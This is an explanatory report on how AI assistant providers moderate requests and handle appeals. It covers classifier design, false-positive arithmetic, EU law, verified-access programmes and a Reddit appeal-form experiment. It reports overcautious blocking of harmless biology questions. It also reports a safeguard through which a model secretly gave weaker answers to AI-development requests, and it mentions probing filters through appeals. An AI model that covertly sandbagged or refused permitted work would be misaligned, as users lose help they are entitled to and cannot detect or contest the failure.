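# Appeals against automated AI moderation: how they run, what triggers human review, and what records they leave

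## How automated moderation makes decisions and mistakes

Automated moderation is the use of software to enforce a company's rules about what people may post, share or ask for on its service. Social media platforms use it to remove posts and suspend accounts. Companies that run AI assistants, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, use it to refuse requests, cut off answers, restrict features and close accounts. Each of these actions is an automated moderation decision. Some of these decisions are wrong. An appeal is a user's request that the company review a decision and reverse it if it was wrong.

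Appeals developed on social media, where a post usually exists before anyone moderates it. With an AI assistant, several layers of software can stop an answer before or while the model writes it, so the answer may never exist.

### The path of a message

Suppose a pharmacology student asks an assistant how snake venom lowers blood pressure. The question is harmless. Scientists developed captopril, a common drug for hypertension, by isolating the components of venom that make blood pressure drop sharply. But the question concerns a toxin, so it is close to the limits AI companies set on biology questions.

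The model that writes the answer has already learned some of the company's rules in training. According to the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, OpenAI trained it to refuse requests that clearly enable harmful actions such as malware deployment or credential theft. A refusal here is the model's own answer declining the request, and it can be partial. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe-completions", a form of training that aims at a safe answer instead of a yes-or-no judgment of the user's intent. The student might then get an explanation of the mechanism without a laboratory procedure for isolating the toxin.

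Separate software also checks the conversation. A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, here roughly "allowed" and "not allowed". A classifier block is a stop that such a program imposes regardless of what the main model would have answered. Anthropic's classifiers are themselves versions of Claude, according to the company's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), and several can run at once, each looking for one type of harm. For images of child sexual abuse, the company instead uses hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with a database of known material.

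*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic built one such system against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. The researchers listed permitted and restricted categories in ordinary language, such as explaining high-school chemistry (permitted) and acquiring restricted chemicals (restricted). A language model generated thousands of example conversations from the list, and the team used them to train two classifiers, one for the user's prompt and one for the model's output. As the model writes its answer, the output classifier estimates at every token (a word or piece of a word) the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set limit, the answer stops there, so the block rests on a prediction about an unfinished answer. In one version, the score at any point is the highest value so far, so a reassuring sentence later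 in the answer cannot lower it.

Running a powerful classifier on every message is expensive, so companies screen messages with a cheaper one first. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 describes a fast classifier that checks only whether a conversation is about cybersecurity. If it is, a second model reasons about the content, classifies the answer by type of threat, and blocks it if the risk is high. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a similar arrangement, in which a "probe", a very small classifier that uses the numbers the model computes internally, screens all traffic. It passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which examines the question and answer together. The probe can wrongly flag exchanges quite often, because this doesn't affect the user unless the stronger classifier makes the same mistake.

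What happens after a flag depends on the product. In ChatGPT, a flag usually results in a warning or a block, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, and OpenAI may also stop the user from sharing the chat. In Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, a biology flag sends the question to a less capable model, Opus 5, so the student would still get a reply about venom.

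The message may also count towards a judgment about the account. OpenAI's system card says that accounts which reach defined levels of cyber risk may go to automated review and, "in certain cases", to manual human review. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, remove some capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. The card gives no figures for these levels, which vary by product. It calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" in a field where defenders and attackers do much the same work. If individual flags count towards an account's risk level, wrong flags count too, and a security researcher who triggers the classifier every day for good reasons will look worse than an attacker who triggers it once. This accumulation matters more now that OpenAI has worked on safeguards that use context across conversations for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of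 September 2026.

### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A classifier gives each item a numerical score for how strongly it resembles a violation, and the system acts on items that score above a threshold. A false positive is a permitted item or user that the system treats as a violation, and a false negative is a violation that it lets through.

Raising the threshold score for flagging a message can reduce wrongful flags but let more violations through. Suppose four permitted messages score 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.75, and three violating ones score 0.55, 0.7 and 0.9. With the threshold at 0.5, the system catches all three violations but wrongly flags two permitted messages. At 0.8, it flags no permitted messages but misses two violations. No threshold gets everything right because the two groups' scores overlap, so the company has to choose which kind of error it would rather make.

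In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). Other things being equal, that means fewer wrongful removals and more violating posts left up.

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that the filter would affect many legitimate users. It reasoned that misuse could be catastrophic and that the alternative was to delay the release for weeks or months. The blocked area included a "safety margin" of content that was very likely benign but close to the boundary with harmful content. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed this margin, and biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model fell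 by about 85% in its own tests.

Anthropic achieved that improvement by rewriting the rules behind the classifier, producing new training data and retraining it, rather than by adjusting its threshold. As a result, the scores of harmless and dangerous questions overlapped less. A better classifier can reduce both false positives and false negatives, and OpenAI claims such a gain for GPT-6 Astra, which it describes as both safer with harmful requests and less prone to refuse harmless ones. Any given classifier still has to trade one error against the other, but the trade-off eases as the technology improves. Anthropic gives no figure for false negatives in its post. It says the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use content (content with both beneficial and dangerous applications), so it is unclear how much detection the company gave up.

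Companies can also reduce false positives by changing the rule. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives than before, partly because users may now search for software vulnerabilities with the model, though not write exploits for them. Whether a block is a false positive depends on the rule in force at the time, so blocking the same request from the same user to look for a vulnerability could be correct one month and wrong the next.

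People disagree about what falls under a rule, even when the rule is fixed. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser, 2020), a survey of research on abuse detection, cites one team that questioned 10 to 15% of the human labels in two widely used datasets. Developers train and test classifiers against such labels, so errors in the labels make the measured error rates less reliable.

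### Why most flags can be wrong

When violations are rare, a classifier can be right about almost every message and still be wrong about most of the messages it flags. Consider a hypothetical service that handles 100 million messages, of which 0.1% break the rules. Its classifier catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.2% of the other messages. It therefore flags about 290,000 messages, of which about 200,000 break no rules.

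| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating messages | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Permitted messages | 199,800 | 99,700,200 | 99,900,000 |
| All messages | 289,800 | 99,710,200 | 100,000,000 |

Of the 289,800 flags, 199,800 are wrong, or about 69%. The false positive rate is tiny, but it applies to a group almost a thousand times larger than the group of violators. In general, if *b* is the share of messages that break the rules (the base rate), *c* the share of violations that the classifier catches and *f* the share of permitted messages that it wrongly flags, then

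share of flags that are wrong = (1 − *b*) × *f* ÷ [(1 − *b*) × *f* + *b* × *c*].

The share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on how common violations are. It would be only 18% if 1% of messages broke the rules, but 96% if 0.01% did. The most serious categories, such as help with weapons, are presumably also among the rarest, so they probably have the highest share of wrong flags.

The 0.2% in the example is a realistic order of magnitude. Anthropic reports, from its own measurements, that its first generation of constitutional classifiers raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, and that the newer system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month on one model. With the other assumptions unchanged, 81% of flags would be wrong at the first rate and 36% at the second.

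The same arithmetic explains why a second check helps so much. In the example, one in a thousand messages is a violation, but among flagged messages it is almost one in three. Suppose a second classifier examines only the flagged messages and confirms 95% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones. That would leave 85,500 correct flags and 9,990 wrong ones, reducing the wrong share from 69% to about 10%. This works only if the second classifier does not tend to make the same mistakes as the first, which it may well do if the two have similar training data.

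Readers can easily confuse the share of flags that are wrong with the share of permitted content that gets flagged. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, wrote in July 2026 that, according to leaked Meta documents, the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content "incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77 percent of the time". The post does not give the denominator. If 77% of the deleted posts were nonviolent, Meta's system performed a little worse than the invented classifier above. If Meta deleted 77% of all nonviolent posts in Arabic, only 23% of them would have remained on the platform. The first reading is much more likely, but the wording allows either.

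Average error rates also don't show which users are most affected. seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports 43 blocks among 120 harmless exam questions that an anonymous tester put to Fable 5 before the August update. None of the 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics triggered the classifier, but all 15 in high-school biology did, including one about natural selection in giraffes. Fifteen questions per subject, tested at one time and through one program, are too few for a reliable rate, though the pattern fits Anthropic's own account of how broadly it had set the classifier to block. A biology teacher could have been blocked far more often than a philosophy teacher with the same subscription. On social media, errors can depend on the speaker as well as the topic. Kiritchenko and colleagues cite a 2019 finding that leading toxicity detectors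 were 1.5 times more likely to mark posts by Black writers as offensive.

### Where appeals came from

Platforms had long used spam filters, keyword blacklists and hash matching, but for limited purposes. In 2017, Facebook described its use of artificial intelligence to find and remove violent extremist content as "fairly recent", according to the EFF's *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026). Users who lost posts or accounts often had little idea why and few ways to object.

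In May 2018 a group of academics and civil liberties organisations published a short list of minimum standards for content moderation. *Santa Clara Principles 1.0* (Raicu, Suzor and colleagues, 2018) asked companies to publish how many posts and accounts they flag, remove and suspend, to tell each affected user which rule was at issue and how the company detected the content, and to offer an appeal to a person who had no part in the original decision. Apple, Facebook, Google, Reddit, Twitter and others endorsed the text, but very few have fully met its demands, according to the Santa Clara Principles coalition's own history. The commitments were voluntary, and during the COVID-19 pandemic some services suspended their appeals just as platforms were relying more on automation. The coalition later issued a revised version.

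The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU regulation of October 2022, sets common rules for online intermediaries, particularly platforms such as social networks and marketplaces (European Parliament, *Digital Services Act*, 2022). It requires them to give users clear and specific reasons for moderation decisions, as the European Commission explains, and entitles users to contest those decisions with the platform or before an independent dispute body.

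An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers automated decisions of every kind. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions for consent, contract and legal authorisation require safeguards, which may include the right to human intervention, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*.

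Under the DSA, appeals became a mass procedure. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports almost 50 million reversed decisions in two years. Providers of AI assistants adopted the practice later and more loosely. The May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* invites users to appeal enforcement actions by email or through customer support, and says that the company "may reassess". Anthropic published a DSA transparency report in February 2026, but it covers only certain features of Claude.ai because the company considers the rest of the service outside the regulation.

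## Which decisions can be appealed

OpenAI and Anthropic let users appeal against bans and warnings, but neither describes an appeal against a single refused answer, which is probably the decision users meet most often. In the July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, the examples of enforcement action are account restrictions, warnings, limits on sharing content, blocked search results, restrictions on GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT that users build) and moderation of the company's forums. Users can appeal against such actions through a form. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeal* covers bans, warnings and organisations whose access the company has paused.

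### Six kinds of decision

A refusal and a classifier block can look similar to a user. OpenAI gives the example of someone who asks GPT-5.5 for code that exploits a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. In one outcome, the user sees a notice that the chat "was flagged for possible cybersecurity risk" and advice to rephrase the request or apply for verified access. In the other, the model itself declines to write the exploit and offers defensive help, such as a tool that checks which version of the software a site runs. Either way, the user doesn't get the exploit but can reword the request and try again.

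Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that when a safeguard blocks a request, Claude often reruns it on a less capable model, shows a notice and labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on the less capable model until the user switches back, and the original request may trigger the safeguard again if it is still in the conversation. Users can turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. They can also report a wrong block through a "Send feedback" option. Anthropic uses these reports to refine its safeguards but doesn't promise to rule on individual cases.

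OpenAI also reroutes some requests that its systems flag for cybersecurity. *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's guide for developers, acknowledges that the company may occasionally flag legitimate activity. The request logs show which model answered, and users of the command-line tool see a notice, which OpenAI planned to extend to its other products. For some cybersecurity and biology requests, OpenAI instead tells the user that extra safety checks will take time and offers the option of switching to a faster model that may be less capable.

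Users can contest a warning, either through a link in the email OpenAI sends or, for Anthropic's warnings, by writing to the company. A warning doesn't restrict a user's access at first, but it moves the account closer to a ban. According to OpenAI's transparency report for 2024, an automated system tracks each account's history of violations and sends the warnings. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* describes a warning as "a notice, not an immediate suspension". However, OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* discloses that the company counts warnings as suspensions of service in its DSA statistics, so readers could overestimate how many people lost access.

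A demand to verify age or identity is different because the user can usually satisfy it without showing that the company made a mistake. OpenAI may deactivate the accounts of people who don't complete a required check. In Italy, users have 60 days to verify their age, after which OpenAI disables the account until they do. OpenAI offers an appeal against a wrongful deactivation but describes none against the demand itself. For Anthropic's identity checks, an outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the user's identity document and selfie. Anthropic rejects photocopies, digital driving licences and student cards, so someone without an accepted document may fail the check without having broken any rule.

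Suspensions and bans have the clearest appeal routes. People as well as software may take part in these decisions. OpenAI says in its 2024 report that the violations behind a termination are typically identified through manual review, but that an automated system may disable access after repeated misuse. Claude users must log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form. If Anthropic has paused an organisation for unusual activity, a member whose own account is in good standing can click "Request a review".

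| Decision | Who or what decides | Can the user see it? | What can undo it | Contesting it at OpenAI | Contesting it at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model, as trained | Usually, though a partial answer can obscure it | Rewording the request | No listed appeal | No listed appeal |
| Classifier block | A separate classifier | Usually, through a notice | Editing the message or gaining verified access | Advice to rephrase or apply for verified access | "Send feedback" |
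| Switch of model | A classifier and rerouting software | In Claude, yes; at OpenAI, depending on the product | Editing the message or switching back | Report of a false positive | "Send feedback" |
| Warning | Software that tracks violations, or staff | Yes | A successful appeal | Link in the email, or form | Email |
| Age or identity check | The company's verification rules | Yes | Completing the check | Appeal against a resulting deactivation | No separate appeal listed |
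| Suspension or ban | Software, staff or both | Yes | A successful appeal | Link in the email, or form | Form after login; review request for paused organisations |

### The case for making every refusal appealable

The argument for a general right of appeal has four premises:

1. A refusal is a decision by the company, which it makes through software.
2. Some refusals are wrong.
3. The user bears the cost of a wrong refusal.
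4. Review can correct it.

If all four hold, every refusal should be open to appeal.

Companies train models to refuse particular kinds of request, so a refusal can be a moderation decision, even though a company might describe it as ordinary model output. In the React example, the classifier and the model enforce much the same policy with the same result. If users could appeal only against classifier blocks, a company could reduce its appeals by training the model to refuse the same requests instead, without allowing any more requests.

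Some blocks are almost certainly wrong, but estimates of how many vary widely. Fable 5's classifiers blocked 36% of the anonymous tester's exam questions, about 700 times the 0.05% block rate that Anthropic measured in real use of its newer constitutional classifiers. The two figures come from different classifiers and very different samples. Most ordinary traffic is far from any sensitive subject, while the exam included many biology questions. Both figures also measure blocks by classifiers, so they are weak evidence of how often a model wrongly refuses on its own.

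As of September 2026, Anthropic reports, without giving figures, that its safeguards have the lowest false positive rates in biology, the development of advanced language models, and "distillation", which here means attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning. For cybersecurity, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* tells users to expect "high fallback rates", even though the model can help with routine security tasks.

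These rankings depend on what the company counts as an error. In its August post on biology, Anthropic defines a false positive as a block on content outside the area the classifier is meant to guard. Much professional research in virology and toxicology lies inside that area because it could also help an attacker. Blocking a legitimate vaccine researcher may therefore not count as a false positive, and the researcher would lose an appeal decided only on whether the classifier had followed its rule.

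Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model has written anything. It does this in the three categories with the lowest false positive rates, and says the aim is to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. A user whose request is blocked by mistake in one of these categories is still charged. More often, users who are wrongly flagged get a weaker answer or lose time, and the flags may also count against their accounts.

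The premise that review can correct the error is the weakest of the four. A platform can restore a post it removed by mistake. After a refusal there may be no answer to restore, so the company would have to let the request through and generate one, perhaps days after the user needed it. Review could still remove a wrong flag from the user's account or improve the classifier for other people, though a company can improve the classifier without ruling on every complaint.

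#### Volume

Suppose a service receives 100 million harmless requests a day and wrongly refuses 0.05% of them, or 50,000. If 2% of the affected users appealed and each case took ten minutes, the company would need about 167 hours of review a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. If appealing took one click and half of them did it, the company would need about 520 people. Appeals against correct refusals would add to this work. The number of reviewers needed depends mostly on how many people appeal, and nobody knows how many would appeal refusals, because no large provider has let them. Even under the present, narrower system, Anthropic has warned users who appeal that its replies are taking longer than normal after a launch and an increase in email.

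The number of refusals is a strong objection to having a person examine every one, but a weaker objection to letting users ask for a review. A company could, for instance, group similar complaints and examine a sample, though that would not give each user an answer.

#### Rephrasing

For most refusals, rephrasing is better than appealing because it takes seconds. It works less well when the user's wording didn't cause the refusal. Anthropic's classifiers also check memory, web search results, files and material from connected services, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. Rephrasing also doesn't help a toxicologist whose whole subject is restricted.

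Rephrasing can also be risky, because OpenAI lists attempts to circumvent its safety filters among the reasons for a warning. A person who rewords a harmless question five times in good faith may look to an automated system like someone trying to get past the filter. It would be unfair to hold those attempts against the user, since OpenAI advises users to rephrase after a wrong flag.

#### No fixed rule

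A reviewer needs a standard for judging whether a decision was wrong, and a classifier's written categories can serve as one. In its DSA transparency report, however, Anthropic describes Claude as learning to use judgment about harm instead of memorising a list of banned topics. Such a model may refuse a request that no rule forbids, or answer the same request differently on another day.

This makes review harder but still possible. The companies publish usage policies, so a reviewer can check whether the request broke one. If it didn't, the company should be able to give another reason for the refusal. Reasonable people could still disagree about some cases, such as a cruel joke about a public figure, and in those a reviewer might only replace the model's judgment with their own.

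#### Probing the filter

Attackers could use appeals to learn where the filter's boundary is. Each refusal already gives them a little information, and an appeal could confirm whether the company considers that refusal a mistake. A detailed explanation would reveal more. The danger is greatest for requests involving weapons and cyberattacks, where one successful method can do great harm, and much smaller for requests such as a violent scene in a novel.

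A company can limit this by capping the number of appeals, requiring a verified account or naming only the broad category that applied. OpenAI warns that it may act against users who misuse its complaints process. The warning may deter attackers, but it could also deter people who are unsure whether their complaint is good enough.

Together, these objections are reason enough not to require an individual ruling on every refusal, at least while nobody knows how many people would ask for one. They apply much less to a narrower proposal that would let users report any refusal easily and give them a proper appeal when the refusal counts against their account or keeps blocking legitimate work.

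### Where EU law draws the line

Article 20 of the DSA requires online platforms to handle complaints about four kinds of decision: removing content or making it less visible, suspending or ending service to the user "in whole or in part", suspending or closing the account, and restricting the user's ability to earn money from content. The platform must have made the decision because it considered information from the user illegal or against its terms. Under the same article, someone who reported a post can contest the platform's decision not to act on it.

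An account ban and the removal of a GPT from OpenAI's public store both fit this list easily. An ordinary refusal fits badly, because the company has declined to produce something new rather than removed something the user provided. A user could argue that a block partially suspends the service because of what she typed. That argument is more plausible for someone who loses a feature for a month than for someone who loses one answer.

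For a decision to be appealable under the DSA, the service must also first qualify as an online platform, which stores information and spreads it to the public at the user's request. A private conversation with a chatbot isn't spread to the public, although one that the user shares through a public link may be.

Anthropic counts only parts of Claude.ai as covered and presents its model training and prompt classifiers as protections that also apply outside those parts. OpenAI lists ChatGPT itself among the services in its report for 2025, along with ChatGPT's search function, GPTs, a developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. The two companies may differ less in practice, since OpenAI says that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, and its report for 2024 limited the coverage of ChatGPT to account terminations for content violations and moderation of particular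 features.

In April 2026 a European Commission spokesman said that language models needed case-by-case assessment, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Reviews Whether ChatGPT Falls Under EU Digital Services Act Rules* (2026). On 31 August the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, as it announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT's search function averaged about 185.6 million monthly EU users in the six months to the end of September, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

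The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer from the model alone or search the web (Business Standard, *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*). It is still unclear how far the new duties apply to ordinary chat. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) compare the case with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its messaging. They also write that the chat function could arguably be treated as a "related system" of the search engine, which would require OpenAI to assess the risks chat creates.

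Even under that reading, designation as a search engine would not give users a new right to contest a refused answer, because Article 20 applies to online platforms. The extra duties, which apply from January 2027, include risk assessments, independent audits and data access for researchers. They concern the system as a whole, though they might lead OpenAI to examine whether ChatGPT refuses too many questions about elections or health.

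Whether Article 22 of the GDPR covers a decision depends on how seriously it affects the person, not on the type of service. The regulation's examples of a "similarly significant" effect are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment by software without human intervention. One refused question about snake venom is far below that level. A ban that stops a freelance programmer from finishing paid work comes much closer, especially if there is no equivalent service. Article 22 doesn't apply if a person really made the decision.

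### Verified access for professionals

Neither law does much for biologists or security researchers whose legitimate questions are about restricted topics. AI companies instead offer programmes that check who these users are and relax the filters for them. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and only participants in its trusted access programmes can use Mythos 5.1.

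Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels of access: Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Applicants describe their security work, let Anthropic verify their identity and confirm that they have the required security controls. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. Individuals can apply only for Defense access and need a paid plan. Anthropic reviews organisations for Specialized access in collaboration with the US government. It may reject an organisation for various reasons, including the nature of its work, where it operates and whom it serves. It can also narrow or withdraw access later.

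For biology, Anthropic has a similar Life Sciences Verification Program for organisations. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose consistent with the institution's mission. OpenAI also has a *Life Science Research Special Access Program* for select institutions with service agreements, where it acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. For its current cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, OpenAI says that approval doesn't reduce refusals by itself, because someone must also enable the access for the request in question.

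These programmes solve a problem that an appeal often can't. An appeal reviewer decides whether the company made a mistake in a past case, while in a verification programme the company decides whether to trust a person or organisation with future requests and, if so, applies a different rule to them. The vaccine researcher may therefore have a strong application for verified access even without grounds for an appeal.

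But verification is a poor substitute for an appeal when the company has made a mistake. The pharmacology student who asked about venom has no laboratory of her own and may not want to send anyone her passport. She would have to prove she is trustworthy to ask a question that should have been allowed anyway. NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) that developers match their access controls to the risk of each tool, and that the platforms hosting the tools keep access equitable. By that standard, an identity check makes more sense for a request to design a virus than for a question about a blood-pressure drug.

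Verified users still need a way to contest mistakes, because the filter can block work that their approval covers as well as requests that remain off limits to them, such as developing ransomware. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to a new participant, offers a special form for escalating suspected false positives. This is closer to an appeal against a classifier block than anything Anthropic describes for ordinary users. It also suggests that such a procedure is workable when the group is small and the company knows who is asking, which reduces the number of cases and the risk of probing.

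### Apps built on another company's model

Many people use AI models through someone else's product. For example, a pupil might ask a homework app about natural selection, and the app sends the question to Claude through Anthropic's API, which lets other software use the model. If a classifier blocks the question, the app receives a response with a code for why the model stopped. The question goes to another model only if the developer has set up a fallback. The developer also decides what the pupil sees, which may be a clear explanation or just "Something went wrong".

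The pupil has no obvious person to appeal to. She has no account with Anthropic, and the app's developer may not control the classifier. In other arrangements, the developer has some control. Microsoft's guide to false positives in Azure AI Content Safety, its filtering service, tells developers to check the flagged content, try different severity thresholds and, if that fails, send the details to Microsoft's support team. The guide doesn't describe a way for an app's users to appeal.

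It therefore makes sense for users to complain first to the developer, who can see what happened and may be able to fix it. If the model provider caused the problem, the developer should pass the complaint on. The developer may choose not to, since a small company may prefer to lose one user than spend time dealing with technical support.

More is at stake when the provider acts against the whole app. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on violations across their entire account, so some users' prompts can put the service at risk for everyone else. A ban on the developer would cut off users who have done nothing wrong, and only the developer could appeal it.

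Verified access doesn't easily pass through an app either. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* reserves it for approved internal work and excludes customer-facing apps. Anthropic accepts applications from firms whose own staff use the model to do security work for customers, but doesn't yet accept them for products that customers operate themselves. As a partial exception, some coding tools and other apps built on Claude let a security professional link the app to their own verified status.

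### Switches that the user cannot see

People can't appeal a decision they don't know about. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in the system card that the model would recognise requests aimed at developing advanced language models and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. A researcher could have received a deliberately weaker answer and concluded that the model was bad at the task or that her own idea was bad.

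Willison (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic apologised after a public outcry and made the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now fall back openly to another model, and API developers would receive a reason. Willison welcomed the change but thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusal.

Anthropic's explanation for originally choosing a hidden safeguard has merit. Attackers can test a visible safeguard until they find a way around it, so the company has to make it robust, which takes time. It could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner "with very few false positives". In a hypothetical case, a visible filter might wrongly affect 1,000 people, 600 of whom solve the problem by rephrasing, which leaves 400 with a bad answer. A hidden filter might leave only 200 with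 a bad answer, though none of them could do anything about it.

Outsiders could not check the figure of 200. People who don't know the filter affected them can't report its mistakes, so the company would lose one of its main ways of finding them, and a low number of complaints would look like evidence of accuracy. A general disclosure in a system card doesn't solve this, because users learn from it that the safeguard exists but not when it has acted. If a company believes an immediate notice would help attackers, it could tell the user later or record the switch where the user can find it, but the user can't appeal until then.

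## How an appeal runs from filing to remedy

People who know about a decision may still not find out where to contest it. In *How to file an appeal to unlock access*, a user of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line AI tool, describes an error message that told them to submit an appeal but didn't say where. The only route they knew of was inside another Google app. An OpenAI customer had a similar problem in December 2025, according to *False Positive Account Deactivation*. The account closure notice mentioned only the help centre, and the customer replied by email, got no answer, and then tried the company's public forum. Both reports come from the users themselves, so they are evidence that such failures happen, but not of how often.

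### Reaching the form and proving ownership

The easiest appeal channel for a platform to set up is a contact page or an email address. According to *User Appeals*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), this takes almost no technical investment, but at larger volumes staff spend too much time working out which decision a message is about. Bigger platforms therefore put a personal link in the notice, so the system can fill in most of the case details.

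In May 2026, OpenAI still relied on email and customer support, but it now directs people who have lost an account to the link in the emailed notice. It also has a public form for those who can't open the email and a help-centre chat for those who never received one.

Anthropic requires people to log in to appeal a ban, which proves that they control the account. When they appeal a warning by email, it asks for account information instead. Without some such check, a thief whose misuse led to a ban could ask for the account back. But the real owner may no longer be able to log in, for instance because the thief changed the password.

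OpenAI's public form avoids that problem, but the company asks users for more information: a user ID and an organisation ID, the dates of any suspected break-in and, if there were unauthorised charges, the last four digits of the card, the issuing bank and the billing postcode. Users who can't open their account may struggle to find their user ID if they never wrote it down. A company that offers both routes shuts out fewer people but has more checking to do.

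When a classifier blocks a single request, the block message may link to something other than an appeal. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes a block that occurred when he asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to find interesting patterns in some new configuration options. The message linked to an application for the Cyber Verification Program. He could ask for different treatment in future, but the message offered no review of whether this block was a mistake.

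In *Cyber blocks*, a user of Cursor, a code editor that runs on several companies' models, says Anthropic told them to apply through Cursor, but they found no way to do so there. According to a reply on Cursor's forum, the company was still working on a way to apply and would serve enterprise teams first.

### What the user has to write

Some appeals require no argument. The email service Mails.ai screens outgoing messages and refuses some as unsolicited marketing. Mails.ai's *Ask for a second review of a refused message* explains that the sender can press a button beside the refusal to have a second reviewer judge the same text under the same policy. This is quick, but the sender can't add anything the first reviewer didn't know.

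To appeal a rejected post on Khoros, whose software companies use to run online communities, a user clicks "Appeal Decision" and chooses a category: misclassified, context missed, false positive, policy clarification or other. According to Khoros' *AI Moderation*, the user must also give a reason of 10 to 2,000 characters and can add up to 1,000 characters of context. "I disagree" is long enough to meet the minimum. Fixed categories make appeals easy to count, but most people couldn't say how "misclassified" differs from "false positive", so the counts may not mean much.

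Free text matters most when the classifier lacked context. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's forum, tanwe says that OpenAI closed the account of a recruiter who had pasted job applicants' CVs into ChatGPT. The applicants worked in computer security, so their CVs contained phrases such as "exploit development". If the post is accurate, the recruiter could have explained this in two sentences, but not by choosing a category on a form.

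TSPA points out that an open text box in an appeal form lets users lie, threaten staff, or send legally important information to people who don't know how to handle it. One-click appeals avoid these problems but bring in many more weak cases.

The DSA leaves room for either design. Article 20(3), reproduced in Prighter's *Internal complaint-handling system*, requires the complaint system to be easy to access and user-friendly, and to help users submit complaints that are "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated". A form with a few clear questions could meet both requirements, but every extra question that helps users substantiate a complaint also makes the system harder to use.

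### The AppealMod experiment

*AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when an appeal takes more effort, working with the volunteer moderators of r/pics, a Reddit picture-sharing community with over 29 million members. Moderators can ban people permanently, and a banned user can appeal by replying to the ban message. A one-line reply could require a moderator to search the user's history and ask several rounds of questions, an imbalance the researchers called "effort asymmetry".

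From April to August 2022, whenever a banned user appealed, software randomly assigned them to a control or treatment group. The 438 users in the control group appealed in the usual way. The 442 in the treatment group received an automatic reply with a link to a form, and moderators saw a user's messages only after the user had completed it. The moderators had agreed to the experiment, but the users didn't know they were in one. The university's ethics board had approved running it without individual consent.

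The form asked users to copy the reason for the ban from the notice, describe what they had done and why, say how they would avoid repeating it, and explain in their own words the rule they had broken. They then had to pick which of five comments the community should allow. Users took a median of 4 minutes and 50 seconds to complete the form. A person always made the final decision.

| | Usual process | With the form |
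|---|---|---|
| Users who appealed | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals that moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Toxic appeals that moderators saw | 58 | 5 |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |

The form cut appeals reaching moderators by 70%, including most of the abusive ones. Moderators answered 80% of the appeals they saw in the treatment group, compared with 60% in the control group. But among all appellants, including those who gave up, the share who heard from a moderator fell from 60% to 24%.

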